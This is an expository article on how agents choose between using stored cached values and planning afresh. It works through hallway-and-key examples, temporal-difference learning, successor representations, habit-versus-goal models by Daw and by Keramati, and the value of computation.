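# When to Reuse a Stored Value and When to Plan Afresh: Arbitration Under Limited Computation

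## Cached values, planning and the choice between them

An agent, such as a person, a rat or a computer program, can choose an action using a value it has already stored, or it can work out afresh where each action leads and how good the result would be. Looking up a stored value is quick, but the value may be out of date. Working out the consequences takes more time and effort but reflects current facts. Arbitration is the process that determines which method the agent uses for a given choice. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it as a contest between habit and deliberation. Computer scientists face it when they decide how a program should use its computing time, and economists when they ask why people and firms stick to old rules after conditions have changed.

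Many of the values an agent might store are instrumental, meaning they measure how useful something is for getting something else the agent wants. A car key has instrumental value, while whatever the agent wants for its own sake has terminal value. Deriving instrumental values from terminal ones takes computation, which every real agent has in limited supply. The LessWrong essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes instrumental value as a shortcut for computing plans and argues that an agent should discard the stored value wherever the shortcut fails. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, argues against the claim that agents that want resources for their own sake will always gather them much better than agents that want them only as a means to something else. If that claim were true, a capable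 agent would have to store the value of its means and act on them without consulting its ends.

### A key and three doors

In this example, an agent starts each day in a hallway with a key on a hook at the far end. Fetching the key takes 3 points of effort. The key opens three doors, but the agent may open only the one named that day by a sign in the hallway. Each door is equally likely to be named. The red room holds a prize worth 10 points, the blue room 6 and the green room 2. The agent can also stay in the hallway, which takes no effort and gives no reward. Holding the key gives no reward in itself, and the key goes back on its hook each night.

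In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning to act from reward, the hallway and holding the key are states, and fetching, staying and opening a door are actions. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. The long-run value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

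The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The day in the hallway is short, so γ can be 1 here.

An agent can learn these values without any knowledge of what leads to what. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the standard rule, the temporal-difference update. After a step from state s to state s′ that brings reward r, the agent computes a prediction error,

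δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The error δ compares what the agent expected at s with what it received plus what it now expects at s′. Neuroscientists adopted the rule as a theory of how animals learn because bursts of firing in dopamine neurons resemble δ.

Suppose the agent stores one value for holding the key and one for fetching it. Both start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent fetches the key every day while it learns. On the first day it loses 3 points and arrives at a state with a value of 0, so the value of fetching falls to −1.5. It then opens the red door and receives 10 points, so the error is 10 and the value of holding the key rises to 5. On the second day, fetching leads to a state with a value of 5, so the error for fetching is −3 + 5 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the value of fetching rises to 0.25.

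| Day | Door | Prize | Value of fetching, end of day | Value of holding the key, end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 10 | −1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | blue | 6 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 3 | green | 2 | 1.38 | 3.75 |
| 4 | red | 10 | 1.06 | 6.88 |

With α this large, the estimates change sharply after every door. A smaller α lets them settle near 6 for the key, which is the average prize, and near 3 for fetching it. These are cached values, stored estimates of future reward that the agent uses without recomputing them. Under model-free control, the agent chooses by comparing cached values. It fetches the key every morning because 3 is more than the 0 points for staying.

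A planner has no stored number for the key. It has a model, that is, a record of where each action leads and what it pays, and it evaluates the consequences at the moment of choice. On a green morning it finds that the walk costs 3 and the door pays 2, which makes −1, so it stays in the hallway. On a blue morning the sum is 3 and on a red morning 7. The key is worth 10, 6 or 2 depending on today's door, and on a morning with no door on the sign it would be worth nothing. The general rule behind this model-based control is

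V*(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′)]

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward of action a, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that it leads to s′. Finding the value of each s′ takes the same calculation, so the planner searches a tree of possible futures.

Over many days, the planner averages (7 + 3 + 0)/3, or about 3.33 points a day, while the agent that uses the cached value averages 3. Planning therefore gains a third of a point a day in this hallway. If it uses computation worth more than that, the agent does better with the stored value.

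One problem with the stored number is that it is coarse. The agent could keep a separate value for each sign, which would let it stay where it is on green mornings without planning. But it would need experience of every door to learn these values, and it would still be slow to adjust to a change. Suppose someone empties the red room overnight and tells the agent. On the next red morning, the planning agent stays where it is. The caching agent walks to the hook, whether it stores one number or three, because being told about the room does not change its stored values. The key's value falls only after the agent opens the red door and finds nothing, and the value of fetching the key falls only on a later day. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, attribute this to the way caching sums up the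 whole future in one number, which leaves the values "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

### Searching part of the way

Most problems are longer than this one. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences, and no supercomputer can follow every line of play in chess to the end of the game, as *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* points out. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to search a few steps ahead and put a cached value at the point where the search stops. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy "plan-until-habit" and write the value of an action as

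Q(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ_cached(s′,a′)

The agent simulates k steps, adds up the rewards it predicts, and then adds the stored value of the action a′ it would take in the state s′ it reaches. The choice is pure habit when k = 0 and approaches pure planning as k grows without limit.

To see how search depth matters, suppose each door opens on a different set of rooms where the agent spends the whole afternoon, and the agent has learned to expect 10, 6 and 2 points from them. At depth 0 it reads off the stored value of fetching, which is 3. At depth 1 it simulates the walk, −3, and adds the stored 6 for holding the key. The total is again 3, so the agent still cannot tell a green morning from a red one. At depth 2 it also simulates opening today's door and adds the stored value of the rooms behind it, which gives 7, 3 or −1 without simulating the afternoon. A little more search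 can therefore make no difference or settle the choice, depending on whether it gets past the fact that varies from day to day.

Keramati and colleagues found signs of this plan-until-habit strategy in people. Thirty participants each played about 400 rounds of a three-step game that gave a reward only at the last step. Someone who looked one step ahead and assigned no value to what came after would have rated both opening moves at zero, but the participants did have preferences. The models that best fitted their opening moves mixed full planning with plan-until-habit and left out pure habit. The result supports the hybrid, but the sample is small and a three-step game allows only one intermediate planning depth, so it doesn't show how far ahead people look in longer problems.

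An agent can also use its model to improve cached values when it has no decision to make. In Richard Sutton's Dyna design, the agent draws imagined steps from its model, or replays remembered ones, and applies the ordinary temporal-difference update to them. After the news about the red room, the agent in the hallway could run through imagined days overnight and start the morning with a value near 2.67 for the key, too low to make the walk worthwhile. It would then stay put, using only the stored value. Researchers use the term decision-time planning for search at the moment of acting, to distinguish it from this kind of search. Russek and colleagues note that Dyna does no better than plain caching when there is too little time for replay or the situation is truly new.

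### What an agent can store

An agent can keep a value or a model from its experience, or it can keep only a policy, such as "fetch the key every morning", with no numbers attached. If a flood raises the penalty for the walk to 7, an agent that has stored a value of 6 for the key can look one step ahead and see that the trip is no longer worthwhile, but an agent with only the policy has no value to compare with the 7. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes similar learners, called actor-critic methods, which choose by propensities to act. These propensities carry strictly less information than the long-run values of the actions.

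Between a value and a model lies the successor representation, which Peter Dayan devised. For each state it stores how many visits to every other state the agent can expect, with later visits discounted. Call this table M, and let w(s′) be the immediate reward in state s′. Then

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) w(s′)

Starting from the hallway, an agent that fetches the key every day can expect one visit to the hook and a third of a visit to each room. Multiplying these expected visits by the reward at each place and adding the results gives −3 + 10/3 + 6/3 + 2/3 = 3, the same value that the temporal-difference rule reached. If the red room is then emptied, only its reward changes, from 10 to 0. The sum drops to −0.33, and the agent can stop fetching the key at once.

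Suppose instead that the prize stays but someone bricks up the red door. Fetching is again worth −0.33 on average. When the agent reaches the door and finds it blocked, it corrects the visits it expects from that spot. But its entry for the hallway still contains a third of a visit to the red room, so the sum there is still 3 and the agent keeps fetching.

Russek and colleagues found this split in simulated mazes. Their agent with a successor representation took the shortest path to a newly placed reward on the first attempt, but it walked towards a new barrier instead of taking the detour. They also simulated agents that rebuild M from a one-step model before each choice or update it by replay. These methods correct some or all of the fault but require more computation.

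| What the agent stores | In the hallway | Work at the moment of choice | Red room emptied | Red door bricked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | "fetch the key" | none | out of date | out of date |
| Cached value | 6 for the key | compare stored numbers | out of date | out of date |
| Successor representation | expected visits, plus the reward in each place | one weighted sum | right at once | out of date |
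| Model | where each action leads and what it pays | search | right at once | right at once |

The last two columns describe an agent that has learned of the change on the spot but has not yet lived through a whole day with it. The successor representation takes more storage than a list of state values because it needs an entry for every pair of states. The hallway, the hook and three rooms take 25 entries instead of 5, and a thousand states take a million. The successor representation's expected visits also assume that the agent will keep behaving as before. People seem to share some of these limits. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues in which participants had difficulty revaluing their options after transitions or policy changed.

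### Habits and goal-directed action

Psychologists drew a similar distinction, between goal-directed actions and habits, well before anyone connected it with these equations. In Dolan and Dayan's account, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it brings about and the agent wants that outcome when choosing. A habit is an action that past reward has reinforced and that persists whatever its outcome is worth now. Daw and colleagues identified goal-directed action with planning and habit with caching. The match is inexact in places, and Dolan and Dayan doubt that the various notions of reflective control all refer to the same thing.

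The standard test of whether an animal is planning or using a cached value is outcome devaluation. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever and then enter the food magazine to get a pellet. Next they lower the value of the pellets by letting the rat eat its fill of them or pairing them with illness. Then they give the rat the lever again but deliver no pellets, a condition known as extinction. A rat that plans should press less from the start, while a rat that relies on the cached value of pressing should carry on. If pellets arrived during the test, a rat relying on the cached value could learn that pressing brings something unpleasant, and it would stop too.

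A drop in pressing does not prove that the rat plans, because an agent with a successor representation would also stop pressing, just as it stopped fetching when the red room was empty. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to change the route, as in the psychologist Edward Tolman's detour mazes, where a barrier blocks the familiar path. Russek and colleagues cite some early evidence that animals cope with detours and conclude that the successor representation in its original form cannot be the whole mechanism.

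After moderate training, rats press a lever less once its food has been devalued, but after extensive training on one lever for one food they keep pressing. Tricomi and colleagues, whose experiment Dolan and Dayan describe, found the same shift in people. Long practice does not always produce a habit, however. Rats that could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Entering the magazine, which is one step from the food, also stayed sensitive. Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive because, in the experiment they reproduce, the difference was significant only when the data were pooled with those from two groups of brain-damaged rats.

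Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves rats sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes them insensitive after only moderate training. Evidently, either form of control can guide behaviour when the other is impaired. A theory of arbitration therefore has to explain which one controls behaviour in a healthy animal, and why that depends on practice, the number of options and the distance from the reward.

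## Models that weigh uncertainty and time

Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that caching and planning each produce an estimate of what an action is worth, and that for each action an animal uses the more certain estimate and ignores the other. A 2011 model also accounts for the time that planning takes.

### Acting on the more certain estimate

To give each system a margin of error, Daw and colleagues replaced single stored numbers with probability distributions. In their simulated tasks a trial ends either with a reward or without one, so the value of an action is the probability that a reward will eventually follow it. Each system keeps a distribution over that probability, wide when the system has little data and narrow when it has a lot. The value that counts for action a in state s is then

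Q(s,a) = mean of Q_tree(s,a) if Var[Q_tree(s,a)] < Var[Q_cache(s,a)], otherwise mean of Q_cache(s,a)

Here "tree" stands for the planner. The agent then picks action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), so it favours actions with higher values. A larger β makes it choose the highest-valued action more often.

Uncertainty in this sense differs from risk. If a coin toss decided whether the red room held its prize, an agent that had seen thousands of tosses would still face a gamble on every visit, but it would have almost no uncertainty about the room's value. An agent that follows this rule uses the more certain estimate even when it is lower, so it can choose a firm estimate of 0.4 over a vague estimate of 0.7.

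Both systems start out equally uncertain, but the planner's uncertainty falls faster because it learns more from each experience. Suppose a rat presses a lever, enters the food magazine and eats its first pellet. The planner records that entering the magazine after a press leads to food, and because it computes the value of pressing from the same record, its estimate of that value improves at once. The cache updates earlier values one step at a time, as it did in the hallway. After a few trials, the planner's estimate of the lever's value therefore has a smaller variance than the cached one.

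A planner's estimates are uncertain for two reasons. First, its beliefs about where actions lead or what rewards they bring may be wrong, though this uncertainty shrinks with experience. Second, it has to prune a large search tree by skipping branches, which introduces an error of unknown size. Daw and colleagues represented this error by adding variance for each step of search, without simulating the pruning. Actions further from the reward therefore get noisier estimates, and practice does not remove this noise. A cached value has almost none of it because the agent recalls the value instead of calculating it.

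Finally, both systems assume that the world may change, so they gradually give old observations less weight and never become completely certain. This forgetting hurts the cache more, because the cache needs more data to reach the same precision.

In an invented example, n is the number of past trials that still affect the agent's estimates, and the agent's memory holds at most 80 trials. The cached value has a variance of 0.4/n, and the planner's estimate has a variance of 0.1/n + 0.003k, where k is the number of steps the planner must search.

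| Action | Trials that still count | Planner's variance | Cache's variance | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press (2 steps), early in training | 10 | 0.016 | 0.040 | planner |
| Lever press, after long training | 80 | 0.007 | 0.005 | cache |
| Magazine entry (1 step), after long training | 80 | 0.004 | 0.005 | planner |
| Lever press, when the rat also pulls a chain for another food | 40 | 0.009 | 0.010 | planner |

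Control of lever pressing passes to the cache after 50 trials. The same switch for magazine entry would take 100 trials, more than the agent remembers. A rat that divides its time between a lever and a chain gets half as much useful data about each, so it never reaches 50 trials' worth for either. The full simulations used Bayesian versions of both learning methods and gave the same pattern, which matches how rats behave after moderate training, after long training, with two foods, and when the action is close to the reward.

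Much of this success depends on the added noise. Without it, the planner would stay in control indefinitely, and nothing outside the model determines how large the noise should be. Daw and colleagues sought a single explanation for a set of qualitative results and did not try to fit the data quantitatively. The model's agreement with rat behavior therefore shows that the explanation can work, but it is little evidence that brains compare variances.

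A harder problem for the model is that its habits save no time. The agent has to know the planner's variance before it can decide whether to use the planner, so it runs the full search on every trial and sometimes discards the answer. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, ask why a habit system should have evolved if it never speeds up a decision. That goes slightly too far, because the cache in the 2005 model is still useful for its greater accuracy after long practice. But the model does imply that a habit takes as long as a plan, and the behaviour of rats suggests otherwise. At a fork in a maze, rats often pause and turn their heads from one arm to the other before choosing, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. They do it much less after long training. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and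 error* points out that controllers that always ran in parallel would produce this behaviour on every trial.

Daw and colleagues suggested that an agent could compare uncertainties at each stage of a search and decide whether to search deeper or use the cached value, weighing the time or calories spent on further search against the better valuation it would give. *When to Plan* (2026) describes earlier AI methods for switching between the two kinds of control as mostly hand-designed rules or uncertainty heuristics that ignore how much computation planning requires.

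### Paying for planning with time

In Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray's model (*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, 2011), before doing any planning, the agent uses only its cache to decide whether to plan. The cache holds a normal distribution for each action's value, with a mean and a standard deviation. For each action, the agent checks whether the expected gain from learning the action's exact value exceeds what it could earn in the time planning would take.

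Exact knowledge of an action's value is worth something only if it changes the choice. Call the action with the highest cached mean a₁ and the runner-up a₂. Learning that a₁ is really worse than a₂ helps, because the agent can switch to a₂. Learning that some other action is really better than a₁ helps too. Any other discovery leaves the choice as it was. So the gain from finding out that action a has the true value x is

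G(x) = Q(a₂) − x, if a = a₁ and x < Q(a₂)

G(x) = x − Q(a₁), if a ≠ a₁ and x > Q(a₁)

G(x) = 0 otherwise

where Q(a₁) and Q(a₂) are the cached means. The agent does not yet know x, so it averages the gain over the bell curve that the cache holds for a. The result is the value of perfect information:

VPI(a) = E[G(x)] = ∫ G(x) P(Q(a) = x) dx

It plans about action a when

VPI(a) > R̄τ

and otherwise uses the cached mean. R̄ is the average reward it has been earning per unit of time, and τ is the time that planning takes. Because the agent applies the test to each action separately, it may plan about one option and rely on the cache for the others.

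Suppose the best action has a known value of 10, and the cached estimate for its only rival has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. The agent has been earning 2 points a minute, and working out the rival's true value by planning would take six seconds, so the agent would forgo 0.2 points. The rival has about a 25% chance of being worth more than 10, and when it is, the average margin is about 1.8. The value of perfect information is 0.25 × 1.8, or about 0.45, which is more than 0.2, so the agent plans. After more practice, the standard deviation falls to 1. The chance that the rival is better is now about 2%, the average margin is under 0.4, and the value of perfect information is about 0.01, so the agent uses the cached value.

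For a bell curve the integral has a ready-made solution. If the rival's mean is a distance d below the best value and its standard deviation is σ, then

VPI = σφ(d/σ) − dΦ(−d/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. An agent can evaluate this quickly, which matters because a slow test would use up the time that it was supposed to save. The formula also shows how much depends on the gap between the options:

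| Gap d | Standard deviation σ | VPI | Decision when thinking costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.45 | plan |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | use the cache |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | plan |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | use the cache |

With a gap of 2, the switch comes at a standard deviation of about 2.1.

### The average reward rate as the price of time

The right-hand side of the test follows from the agent's wish to maximise discounted reward. Let Q be the stored value of acting now. Planning first raises the expected value to Q + VPI but delays everything by τ, so planning pays when

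γ^τ (Q + VPI) > Q, that is, when VPI > (γ^(−τ) − 1) Q

In a task that repeats indefinitely, with γ close to 1, Q is roughly R̄/(1 − γ), the value of an endless stream of average rewards. The factor in brackets is roughly τ(1 − γ), so the product is roughly R̄τ. If γ is 0.99 per minute and the agent earns 2 points a minute, the stream is worth about 200 points, and delaying it by six seconds reduces its value by about 0.2 points. The 10 and the 8 in the worked case are what each action adds to this background value, which cancels out of the gain because it is the same for both.

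R̄ is thus an opportunity cost. A moment of thought costs the agent what it would normally have earned in that moment, so it should think less where rewards come quickly. Keramati and colleagues have the agent track the rate with a running average,

R̄ ← (1 − η)R̄ + ηr

where r is the latest reward and η is a small updating rate. They suggest that the background level of dopamine carries this signal in the brain, as earlier work on how vigorously animals respond had proposed. One reason for caution is that a running average is slow to register a change in the animal's own condition. A hungry rat should put a higher price on its time than a sated one as soon as it gets hungry, and Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't deliver this.

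A single average may also be too simple a measure of the cost of time. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* divides this cost into an opportunity cost, which rises with the rate of reward available outside the activity, and an "apportionment" cost.

Boedecker and colleagues use the same test to explain the finding that promising people large payments can make them worse at tasks that need thought. They give the planner an extra internal reward for learning how the task works, and in their simulations higher promised payments lowered performance on a complex task. They hypothesize that external rewards shift control towards the habit system, which needs less computation. The test alone doesn't imply this. If every reward doubles, the value of perfect information in the worked case goes from 0.45 to 0.90, the reward forgone while thinking goes from 0.2 to 0.4, and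 the agent still plans. Higher pay discourages thought only if it raises the running average by more than it raises the rewards that depend on the present choice.

### Practice, equal options and reaction times

Keramati and colleagues ran their model through the standard devaluation experiment. Simulated rats pressed a lever and entered a magazine for a reward of 1, either 40 or 240 times. The reward then became −1, and the test took place without food. At 40 trials, the value of perfect information still exceeded the reward forgone by taking time to plan, so the model planned, and lever pressing dropped at once to the same rate as the useless alternative. The drop was modest because the model's choice rule was so random that, even before devaluation, it had picked the better action at most 60% of the time. By about 100 trials, the value estimates for the two actions had separated and deliberation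 had stopped. At 240 trials, the simulated rats kept pressing after devaluation.

The simulated agents eventually stopped favouring the lever. No rewards arrive during the test, so the running average of reward falls towards zero, and an agent expects to lose less reward by spending time on planning. Meanwhile the cached values of the two actions move back towards each other, and the value of perfect information rises. When it exceeds this expected loss, the agent starts planning again. In these simulations η was 0.02, so the average halves after about 34 updates without a reward. The model therefore predicts that a heavily trained rat will first press without hesitation and then, some way into the test, start to pause before it acts.

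Guillaume Viejo, Benoit Girard and Mehdi Khamassi later wrote their own version of the model and reproduced the devaluation result, according to the entry *Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed processes* in ModelDB, an online library of neuroscience models. This confirms that the equations produce the result Keramati and colleagues reported. It is less clear whether the effect is general. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, cite failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to make people insensitive to devaluation through long training, although both models suggest that such training should have this effect in a simple enough task.

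When two options are equally good, the 2011 model predicts that habits never form. In the model, forgetting keeps the standard deviations of the value estimates from shrinking to zero, and equal means keep the two distributions overlapping, so there is always some chance that planning will change the choice. This prediction fits an experiment in which rats chose between two levers, one for food pellets and one for a sugar solution that they would work equally hard for. Even after extensive training, the rats immediately cut back on the lever whose food the experimenters had devalued.

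The 2005 model also predicts planning here, but because each lever gets less data. When the foods are clearly unequal, the 2005 model predicts that planning will persist, since the gap between the options doesn't affect its rule, while the 2011 model predicts that the curves will separate and a habit will take over. Keramati and colleagues compared both models with an older account by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal notices its rate of reward changing with its rate of responding.

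| Choice offered during long training | Dickinson's account | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | habit | habit | habit |
| Two levers, same food | habit | habit or planning | planning |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | planning | planning | planning |
| Two levers, different foods of clearly unequal value | habit | planning | habit |

The accounts agree on the first and third cases, which experimenters had tested. In 2011 Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of the other two. They predict that a rat choosing between two levers that deliver the same food would go on weighing them indefinitely, which looks like a weakness. The gain function leads to this prediction because it holds one lever's value fixed while estimating how new information could change the other's. When both levers lead to the same food, most new information would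 change both values together and leave the choice unchanged, so the function overstates the value of planning.

The 2011 model also predicts reaction times. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned by trial and error whether to touch a screen or hold back when a symbol appeared, and the rule later reversed without warning. They took longer to start responding while they were looking for the rule than when they were applying it, and they slowed down again after the reversal. The model also responds more slowly at these times, because it plans until its cached values settle. Keramati and colleagues argue that uncertainty did not simply make people hesitate, because their movements, once begun, took the same time throughout. That rules out general sluggishness, but a single habit system that needs longer to separate closely matched options would also delay only the start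 of the movement.

Their case is stronger for a second set of results. Reaction time grows with the number of alternatives, an effect known as Hick's law, and this difference in reaction time disappears with practice. People in these experiments hear the rules beforehand and make very few mistakes from the first trial. A habit system could account for the slow start, but it couldn't use the instructions, so something else must explain the accuracy. The model correctly predicts that reaction times rise with the number of options, but it predicts a straight line, while Hick found a logarithmic curve.

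### If planning is inexact

The value of perfect information assumes that planning reveals an action's true value. Keramati and colleagues defend this assumption for devaluation experiments, where the animals encounter the changed food before the test, but admit that it can fail when the rules reverse. It also fails at the very start of learning, when the cached values are highly uncertain. The calculation then favors planning, but planning wastes time because the planner has learned nothing either. Boedecker and colleagues call the term "somewhat incorrect" for this reason, though they add that the planner needs fewer observations than the cache and soon becomes useful.

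The simulated planner is also not guaranteed to be perfect, because it searches three steps ahead and then uses cached values for the rest. Part of its answer therefore comes from the same stored values it is supposed to correct.

In the worked case, dropping the assumption that the planner is exact changes the decision. Suppose the planner's estimate of the rival's value has an error with a standard deviation of 3, the same as the cache's. A sensible agent would then average the old estimate of 8 and the new one. This average varies less than the true value, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the expected gain from planning falls from 0.45 to just under 0.20. The agent should now act from the cache. If it instead treats the planner's answer as exact, as the 2011 model does, the gain is only about 0.12, because planning errors sometimes lead it to give up a sure 10.

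Later models face the same difficulty. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* notes that because the exact value of information is so hard to compute, an agent must either assume perfect information or find an approximation. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* makes a similar remark about models that give the agent "oracle" knowledge of how planning will change its estimates. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi, 2013) treats planning as improving an estimate by mental simulation, and uses a single controller to weigh the benefit of simulating against its cost.

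### If planning time varies

The formula uses the same τ for every action, but the simulations are a little more flexible. Each link the planner follows takes 0.08 of a time step, and the agent predicts the length of its next deliberation by averaging its past ones. This prediction will be too low for unusually complex problems and too high for easy ones, so the agent will run some searches that aren't worth the time and skip others that are.

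A more fundamental problem is that the agent can only search completely or not at all for each action. People seem to have options in between. Keramati and colleagues (2016) found that players of a three-step game planned less far ahead when they had less time. An agent that could stop early might benefit from a two-second search when a six-second search would take too long to be worthwhile.

All-or-nothing planning also produces sudden switches between very slow and very fast responses, which Zhang and colleagues call unrealistic. They propose a model without an arbitrator, in which preferences for the available actions build up over time until one reaches a threshold. Habit sets the starting points and current goals drive the build-up. The preference for a strongly habitual action starts near the threshold, so the agent often acts before its goals have had much influence, and decision times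 shorten gradually with practice.

In simulations, this model reproduced the reversal results and the devaluation results with both one and two options. Zhang and colleagues did not fit it to experimental data, so it is a rival explanation that nobody has yet shown to be better. Because the threshold is an input, the model does not explain why an agent should think for one second rather than ten, which the value of time does explain.

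### If the cache misjudges its own accuracy

The 2011 test relies on the cache having accurate standard deviations. Tracking them takes heavy computation, but Keramati and colleagues point out that the agent can do this after each choice, when it updates its values, so the choice itself is no slower. Errors in the standard deviations matter more. If the rival's true standard deviation is 3 but the cache stores 1, the agent estimates the benefit of planning as 0.01 when it is 0.45. It therefore doesn't plan, and loses an expected 0.25 points after allowing for the time planning would have taken.

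This is most likely to happen just after the environment changes. The cached curve is narrow because the old evidence was consistent, and it stays narrow until surprising results come in. In the simulated reversal task, the model kept acting from habit for several trials before its uncertainty rose enough to switch it back to planning.

News that reaches only the planner makes this worse. Suppose the agent in the hallway has made hundreds of trips for the key and then hears that all three rooms are now empty. Its cache still has a narrow curve around 3 for fetching the key. Because the test uses only the cache, the agent never runs the planner, which has the updated information. Keramati and colleagues accept that their model doesn't cover changes that people hear about but haven't experienced, and that people can, at least sometimes, override a habit because of what they hear.

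One remedy is to let something other than the cache's variance trigger planning. In *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, the weight on planning rises when the agent keeps meeting situations it has not met recently. The weight would rise after a change in the agent's surroundings, but not after a change like the empty rooms, which leaves the hallway looking the same.

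The 2005 model avoids part of the problem by comparing both systems, so the planner's uncertainty can affect which system takes control. Keramati and colleagues proposed an experiment to separate the two views. A rat learns, with moderate training, to find food in the right arm of a T-shaped maze, on the same side as a window. The experimenters then place it directly in that arm a few times, with food arriving at random or not at all. This makes the planner less certain but doesn't change the cache, because the rat never stands at the fork. Finally, the rat starts from the opposite end, where the window is to its left. The 2011 model predicts that it will still head for the window, since its average reward has fallen and it loses less by taking time to plan. If it turns right out of habit, the planner's uncertainty must have affected the choice of system, as the 2005 model allows.

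The same disagreement arises over why rats in some experiments have to taste a food in its devalued state before they stop working for it. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting makes the planner's estimates more certain and so gives it control. They predict that rats whose cache system is disabled won't need the taste. On the view of Keramati and colleagues, the planner was already in control, and tasting only supplies the food's new value.

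### Cheaper planning and a less stable world

A faster planner has no direct effect in the 2005 model, which does not include time. Speed matters only if the agent uses it to prune less, which lowers the noise. In the lever example, cutting the noise per step from 0.003 to 0.001 moves the switch from 50 trials to 150. The agent's memory covers only 80 trials, so the habit never forms. Daw and colleagues describe the ideal as roughly tree search without computational limits, and the cache as an approximation that accepts some inaccuracy to simplify the computation. The cache serves the same goals as the planner. On this account, the agent relies on a stored value for the lever because its computation is limited, and an agent with better search would rely on it less.

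In the 2011 model, an agent that plans faster gives up less reward while it plans. If working out the rival action's value takes 0.06 seconds instead of six, the loss drops from 0.2 to 0.002, and the agent plans even when the standard deviation is 1. Faster planning may also raise the agent's average reward rate, R̄, but R̄ would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel the saving. The agent would still act out of habit in some cases. With a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the value of perfect information is about 0.000004, so the agent acts on the stored value even though checking it would take only 0.06 seconds. This is harmless if the standard deviation is right, but if it is wrong, even an agent that plans very quickly can go on acting on an outdated value.

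Instability favours planning in both models. In the 2005 model, it forces the agent to discount old observations faster, which leaves less usable data and favours the system that makes better use of it. If the memory in the illustration shrinks from 80 trials to 30, the planner keeps the lever. Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental Statistics and the Trade-Off Between Model-Based and TD Learning in Humans*, defined the conditions more exactly. They found in theory and simulation that cached learning does worst, relative to planning, when rewards change quickly and individual observations are reliable. An agent should then learn fast from its latest experience, but the cache is slow to pass it back to earlier choices. When they varied the two factors in an experiment, people shifted their learning strategies as predicted.

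In the 2011 model, an agent that expects its values to drift keeps wider distributions over them. If this holds the standard deviation at 3 instead of letting it fall to 1, the value of perfect information stays at 0.45 and the agent continues to plan. A setback that cuts its earnings also favors planning, because the agent gives up less reward by taking time to plan. But frequent change can leave the planner's model out of date, and planning is then worth less than the formula assumes. And an agent that has learned in a stable world has narrow distributions when the first change comes, so it is slowest to start planning when a long-settled value has become wrong.

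## The value of a computation

In the 2011 model, the agent has one computation available for each action, a complete search that takes a fixed time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already set out a more general rule in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treated every step of thinking as an action, worth taking only if the agent expects the improvement in its eventual choice to outweigh the resources the step uses. J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the idea in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Any real agent needs some such rule, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) conclude from this that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

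### The price of one more step

Let b stand for what the agent believes now, and let μᵢ(b) be the worth it expects from option i given those beliefs. If it stops thinking, it takes the option that looks best and expects max μᵢ(b). A computation c would change its beliefs to some b′ that it cannot foresee. The value of that computation is

VOC(c,b) = E[V(b′)] − max μᵢ(b) − cost(c)

Here V(b′) is the payoff the agent can expect if it continues from b′ in the best way, possibly with more thinking, minus the cost of that thinking. The agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops when no computation has a positive value.

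To find V(b′), the agent would have to work out the value of everything it might think about later. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, therefore valued each step as if it were the last:

VOC₁(c,b) = E[max μᵢ(b′)] − max μᵢ(b) − cost(c)

This is the one-step, or myopic, approximation. Suppose the best move in a game currently looks worth α, and the agent could examine one more position that bears on a rival move. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit as

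∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

where p(x) describes how likely the rival's estimated value is to be x after that step. The integral has the same form as in the 2011 model, but p describes the agent's next estimate instead of the rival's true value. The agent can therefore put a price on a short, inexact search.

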